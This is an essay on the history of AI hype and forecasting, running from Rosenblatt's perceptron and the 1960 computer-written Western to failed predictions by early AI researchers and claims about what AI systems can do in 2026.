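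The publicity went much further. The New York Times reported on 8 July 1958 that the Navy, which paid for the work, expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. According to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, Rosenblatt himself claimed it would be possible to build conscious brains that reproduced on an assembly line.

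The Navy's account of the perceptron in the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) doesn't mention walking or consciousness, but it is still overstated. The Navy announced that Rosenblatt had proved the concept of a machine that recognises its surroundings "without any human training or control". The pilot model was about a year from completion, and the evidence came from IBM 704 computer simulations, which had supposedly taught themselves in every case. That summer, Rosenblatt wrote that the type of perceptron he had already tested would, if left alone, end up giving the same answer to everything. He had a mathematical proof that a perceptron would form its own categories if its values decayed over time, but he was still working on the simulations of that version.

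The finished machine, the Mark I, learned with a person's help. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* describes film from the mid-1960s in which a researcher teaches the machine to tell men from women, using switches marked "man / woman" and "wrong / right". The machine classifies the long-haired George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman, and the researcher marks the answer wrong. Kilian Weinberger, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the magazine that the room full of equipment amounted to one neuron. The machine had many units, but only one layer of them learned, so it produced each answer by adding up weighted signals, much as a single model neuron does.

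Rosenblatt (1961), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, blamed part of the scientific hostility to his work on the newspapers, which he compared to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". One Oklahoma headline had announced a Frankenstein monster, a comparison a Louisiana editorial writer had made about Alpha in 1932. Rosenblatt insisted that a perceptron was primarily a model of the brain and that building artificial intelligence was not his main concern. He also conceded that his early reports had lacked mathematical rigour. But some of the excitement came from Rosenblatt himself, who had told readers in a 1958 article that they were about to witness the birth of a machine with human qualities.

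In the same article, Rosenblatt gave a more sober forecast. He expected no practical applications in the immediate future and would not say whether the next stage would take two years or ten. He thought a perceptron could in principle read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands, and that later systems might translate speech, prepare abstracts of scientific papers and help to fly aircraft. He also suggested that a perceptron joined to an ordinary computer might overcome the remaining grammatical obstacles to translation.

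Most of this came true, but after long delays. In the late 1980s, Yann LeCun's team at Bell Labs trained neural networks on handwriting samples until they could recognise the digits in postal codes. Larger networks became practical once researchers could use graphics chips, designed for computer games, to perform thousands of calculations at once, and could draw on the internet for far more training material. Today's chatbots and translation systems are neural networks with many layers. They still learn by adjusting the strengths of connections, although engineers now calculate the adjustments with methods that Rosenblatt's machine could not use. The forecast of a conscious machine is harder to judge, because people disagree about what would count as evidence.

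### A Western written by computer

In 1960, CBS made a television programme called *The Thinking Machine* for the centenary of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The presenter, the actor David Wayne, suggested that the digital computer might prove even more important than the atomic bomb. In the opening minutes, two scientists disagreed about whether machines could think. One would not accept that machines thought until he saw one "producing genuinely new things". The other confidently expected laboratories to produce something close to the robot of science fiction within 10 or 15 years.

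The centrepiece was a short silent Western with a script generated by MIT's TX-0 computer. Garcia (2017), in *Early Frontiers for Computer Creativity*, explains that Doug Ross and Harrison Morse wrote the program in 13,000 lines of code. They supplied the plot elements, the possible actions and rules that modified these, for example to account for how drunk the robber was. They also had to specify facts that a human writer would leave unstated, such as that a man holding a gun keeps holding it until he puts it down. In one script the sheriff shoots the robber, and in another the robber wins.

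CBS also showed a failed version, in which the sheriff puts his gun in the robber's holster and drinks repeatedly from the whiskey bottle while the robber keeps spinning the cylinder of his revolver. This let viewers see that the sensible versions came from a set of rules, without any sense of what a gunfight is for. The demonstration was more honest than IBM's in 1954, which didn't include any sentences the system couldn't translate.

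The Western may have met the first scientist's condition, depending on what he meant by new. Nobody had written those particular scripts, and the program could have produced thousands, but Ross and Morse had supplied everything that could happen in them. The second scientist's deadline passed in 1975. The laboratory robots of those years could slowly navigate specially prepared rooms, far less than robots in films could do. Computer-written scripts took even longer to become useful. In 2016 the film-maker Oscar Sharp shot *Sunspring* from a full screenplay that an AI program had written, and Garcia called the result surrealist science fiction at its trippiest. Today's chatbots write coherent screenplays on request.

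### The giant brain at the office

Garcia thinks the Western made computers less mysterious to viewers and so less frightening. The historian Charles Yood found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases about this fear in IBM's archives. In Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, he argues that the image of the giant brain was perhaps the biggest reason computers were slow to reach their potential in business. It presented the computer as a faster and more efficient thinker, which made office workers expect to lose their jobs. The industry had to run a public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, against an image that IBM had promoted in its own announcement of the Russian translator.

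Yood's archive is good evidence that people worried, but much weaker evidence that the worry slowed anything down, because he gives other explanations that could account for the delay by themselves. The computers of the early 1950s could do little in an office beyond simple jobs such as payroll. Programmers found it hard to model even routine business decisions, and senior executives were reluctant to hand their data to younger computer managers.

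Workers also had stronger reasons for concern than a metaphor. Berkeley had advertised giant brains as doing the work of hundreds of people for the wages of a dozen. The Office of Naval Research newsletter issue that announced the perceptron also summarised a study, done for the state of Minnesota, of a proposal to computerise eight functions that employed 727 full-time staff. The state would need 236 fewer employees, even after counting those who worked in the computer centre.

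Few of these fears came true at first. A 1961 government study of 20 companies that installed large computers found that only nine of the 2,800 employees affected were laid off. Yood warns that this figure is misleading, because some companies could eliminate jobs without dismissing anyone, by moving people to other departments and counting on women to leave when they married or became pregnant.

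## Do the failed predictions count against claims for AI today?

Novak often reports on AI for Gizmodo, and he has compared it with the past most directly in *Kids of 2026 Make Futuristic Predictions* (15 September 2026). He compared forecasts that American children made in 1976 and 1977 about the year 2000 with those a few ten-year-olds had just given the New York Times about 2050. In 1976 a child in Steubenville, Ohio, expected a robot teacher, a robot maid and robots in every job. A child in Denver in 2026 also expected robot butlers, but only for "higher-class citizens", and thought companies would cause a job shortage by using AI instead of people.

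Novak found the old hopes and fears remarkably similar to today's, and he thought some of them had been justified. He wrote that the bionic limbs children imagined in 1976 had in many respects arrived. A child predicted in 1977 that more young people would be unemployed by 2000, and Novak wrote, without giving figures, that AI had since devastated young people looking for work. The Steubenville child also expected a pocket computer "that has everything you can name", which fairly describes a smartphone. Since some old forecasts seem to have come true, people repeating a forecast for fifty years is weak evidence that it is wrong.

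In *Elon Musk* (2026), published on 25 August, Novak used history to question Musk's claim that robots will make everyone rich. He argued that Americans of 1826 would be astonished by how much work machines do now, yet automation never distributed wealth to the poorest by itself, and programmes such as Medicare had to come from government. This objection would apply even if the robots worked perfectly. Novak also counted among Musk's failed predictions his January 2025 statement that Tesla would build about 10,000 Optimus robots by the end of that year, but he spent less of the article on it.

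In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without proper guardrails. In *Florida Man Wants OpenAI to Stop New Models*, Novak (2026) wrote that the AI companies' own calls for regulation felt like an effort to avoid accountability, because their models are not sentient beings and the companies designed them. He didn't mention the robot Alpha, but newspapers in 1932 similarly blamed its will for a gun that its owner had loaded. Still, a system doesn't need to be sentient to be dangerous, and the court filing described dozens of incidents in which AI agents had already caused havoc.

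In *You'll Never Guess Who Trump Is Now Calling 'THE ENEMY'*, published on 8 October, Novak (2026) criticised President Trump's campaign to rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence". He pointed out that a decade ago the term meant AI that had surpassed human intelligence. Novak did not compare it with "electronic brain", but the two names create the same problem. When people use the name of a hypothetical machine for machines already on sale, it becomes harder to tell whether anyone has built the hypothetical one.

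### The argument from past failure

The argument that old failures discredit today's claims comes mostly from other writers, and it starts with predictions by the field's founders. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He also wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up many such predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced this forecast to 1960, though people usually date it to 1965. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had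 moved his date for a machine far cleverer than any human to about 1994, give or take ten years.

These men knew as much about the subject as anyone alive, and their predictions still failed to come true by the dates they gave. They and their colleagues also had reasons to sound confident. Patrick Winston of MIT told Fortune in 1982 that when funding was scarce, researchers found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". David Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, makes a similar charge against today's technology companies in his book *Vaporware, Inc.* In *Back to the Futurity*, Riley (2026) interviewed him about the book and described his subject as the visions of the future that technology optimists promote in pursuit of power and control.

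The press then exaggerated the claims. In 1970 Life magazine announced that Shakey, a robot at Stanford, could travel about the Moon for months without instructions from Earth. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that Shakey could barely negotiate straight corridors.

The programmer Glyph thinks AI has been going through the same cycle since the 1960s. In the summary by Willison (2024), someone discovers a new mechanism, and people outside the field promote it as the path to true AI. It turns out not to be, while practitioners quietly use it in ordinary products, and then someone discovers another mechanism.

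Researchers who need money, companies that need customers and newspapers that need readers will make confident forecasts whether or not the technology is ready. A confident announcement from an AI company today should therefore persuade nobody by itself. But these incentives don't show that the announcement is false, so one has to look at what the machines do to find out whether it is true.

### Wrong dates and wrong claims

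A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Simon was right that a machine could do it but wrong about the date, as Dostert had been about translation. Minsky's forecast is harder to judge, because he didn't say how long a generation was or what would count as a substantial solution. It was plainly wrong by 1997, thirty years after he made it, but it would seem much less strange to someone reading it for the first time in 2026.

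In the same passage as his claim about work, Simon predicted that people would keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage over them, including some manual work in rough surroundings and services that depend on meeting face to face. This follows from what economists call comparative advantage. Even if a machine is better at everything, it makes sense to use it where its advantage is largest. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting a machine with general human intelligence. The passage softens the economic forecast, but Simon still said that machines would be technically able to do any work, and in 1980 they could not.

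But forecasts would be useless if we forgave every late date. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, who later chaired ALPAC, made this objection at a panel discussion in 1961. Minsky had offered to bet that an IBM 704 could read print faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Anyone who has to choose a career or decide what research to pay for needs to know roughly when a prediction will come true, and the optimists were bad at estimating that.

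Sceptics made mistakes about what computers could do. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in 1961 that computers could not translate because translation requires intuition. Computers now translate, so either translation doesn't require intuition or computers can have it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a better prediction in 1963. He wrote that first-rate translation would probably require a computer to have some primitive notion of meaning, and that achieving this might take considerable time and innovation.

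The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the most substantial criticism of the period, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in 1965. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", but he made clear elsewhere that he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the day, which relied on explicit rules and symbols. Muehlhauser judged his criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. His criticisms apply much less to systems that learn from examples. A sceptic can answer that each new method looks like the exception to people who are excited about it, as Glyph's cycle predicts. That answer is reasonable while a method is new and has produced only demonstrations, but it becomes less convincing as the method succeeds at tasks that earlier methods could not do.

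### How typical were the famous forecasts?

People remember Simon's and Minsky's forecasts partly because they failed so badly. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by picking cases for a feature that bears on the conclusion. The website *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) is an extreme example. It labels every entry falsified or open, with no label for predictions that came true, so its closed cases would all be failures even if most forecasters had been right. Novak's collection is less one-sided because it includes people who expected too little of computers, but he still chooses items for their strangeness.

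The website also includes a quotation from the 1970 Life article, in which Minsky expects a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said the reporter had invented other quotations and described demonstrations that never took place. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". Sceptics who cite the quotation as proof of researchers' overconfidence may be relying on press exaggeration, which they also criticise.

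Muehlhauser concluded that excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some of the early scientists expected machines to reach human-level intelligence within a couple of decades. But he thought people often exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions were. Most early publications on AI included no estimate of how long that would take. He suspected that doubters had less reason than optimists to write down a date, which would make the surviving forecasts look more hopeful than the field was.

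After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s, mainly for "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow area. One of them helped the computer manufacturer DEC configure customers' orders and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The 1980s shouldn't simply be counted as another failed prediction of thinking machines, because the promise was mostly about these narrower programs and businesses partly kept it.

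The statistics on old forecasts are also poor. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that about 70 percent came from three groups: only five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. He warned against drawing strong conclusions from such a sample.

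A 1972 survey gives a fairer picture because it includes all its respondents, whatever they answered. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Twenty-seven percent said within 20 years, and they were wrong. But 42 percent said it would take more than 50 years, a period that only began in 2022, so their predictions were not too optimistic.

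Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories and called his investigation incomplete and unsystematic. But he finished it in 2016, so the later success of chatbots cannot have made him judge the early optimists more favorably.

### What AI can do now

One of the two scientists who disagreed on CBS in 1960 wanted to see a machine produce something genuinely new before he would agree that it thought. There are now clear examples in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem in complexity theory that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a number defined for every square table of numbers. A month earlier, OpenAI announced that its models had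 disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Pearl (2026) reported in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*. Computer scientists have relied on this hypothesis to estimate the minimum time a computer needs to solve a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT.

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are better evidence than any of the old demonstrations. The crowd at Macy's had to trust May about what was happening inside Alpha, and IBM's visitors in 1954 saw only sentences that the linguists had prepared. Both proofs come in versions for Lean, a program that checks each step, so anyone can check them without trusting the company that announced the result. Nobody could have planted the answer in advance, because the problem was still unsolved.

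A sceptic can accept the mathematical proofs and still doubt forecasts about other kinds of work. Humanoid robots are the obvious example. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, claimed in January 2026 that they would match human abilities within the year. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes machines that can perform complex tasks they have practised but are very likely to fail at unfamiliar ones. Researchers considered it a sign of progress when a robot from the startup Physical Intelligence nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without training for it. Yann LeCun said in January that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. Simon's guess that people would keep their advantage in rough physical surroundings has so far been more accurate than his deadline.

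Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, makes a sceptical case that allows for recent progress. He argues that AI is real but that the future its promoters advertise is vaporware, the industry's word for products that companies announce and never deliver. He complains that since about 2022 people have used "AI" for spam filters, the most advanced systems and machines that don't exist yet. Companies benefit because the success of one makes the others sound likely. Karpf is right that a spam filter is not evidence about superintelligence. But calling the advertised future vaporware is itself a forecast, and the proofs are a reason to be careful with it. Not long ago, a machine that settled a problem open for over forty years would have sounded like part of that future.

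Forecasts of profit are a separate matter. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, which the forum post *Criticism of AI hypes* reprints in part, the historian Thomas Haigh notes that Amazon lost tens of billions of dollars on its Alexa voice assistants. He expects investors in generative AI to be disappointed even if the technology does everything its makers promise.

### Are today's systems more like brains?

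The systems that write proofs and hold conversations are neural networks, so comparing them to the brain is better justified than it was when IBM made the comparison for the 701. In 1961, Shannon described how computers differed from the brain. A computer of that time did one small operation after another, and a single wrong connection usually caused errors. In the brain, a large share of the neurons are active at once, the wiring looks partly random, and the whole keeps working despite many failures. He suspected that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable function. Neural networks fit that description well, although they run on ordinary digital chips.

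Neuroscientists use artificial networks as models of some brain functions, especially vision, but they consider the two only partly alike. A living neuron sends pulses whose timing can matter, and its branches process incoming signals before it fires. A unit in an artificial network mostly adds up weighted numbers. Nobody has mapped the complete wiring of a human brain, so engineers could not have copied it.

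Some forecasters have based their dates on the brain's computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that power, worked out when computers would match it, and in 1988 expected machines with humanlike abilities by around 2010. Shannon had already identified the weakness in this method. He wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements, the number of neurons he thought the brain had (the true number is about 86 billion), nobody would know how to connect them.
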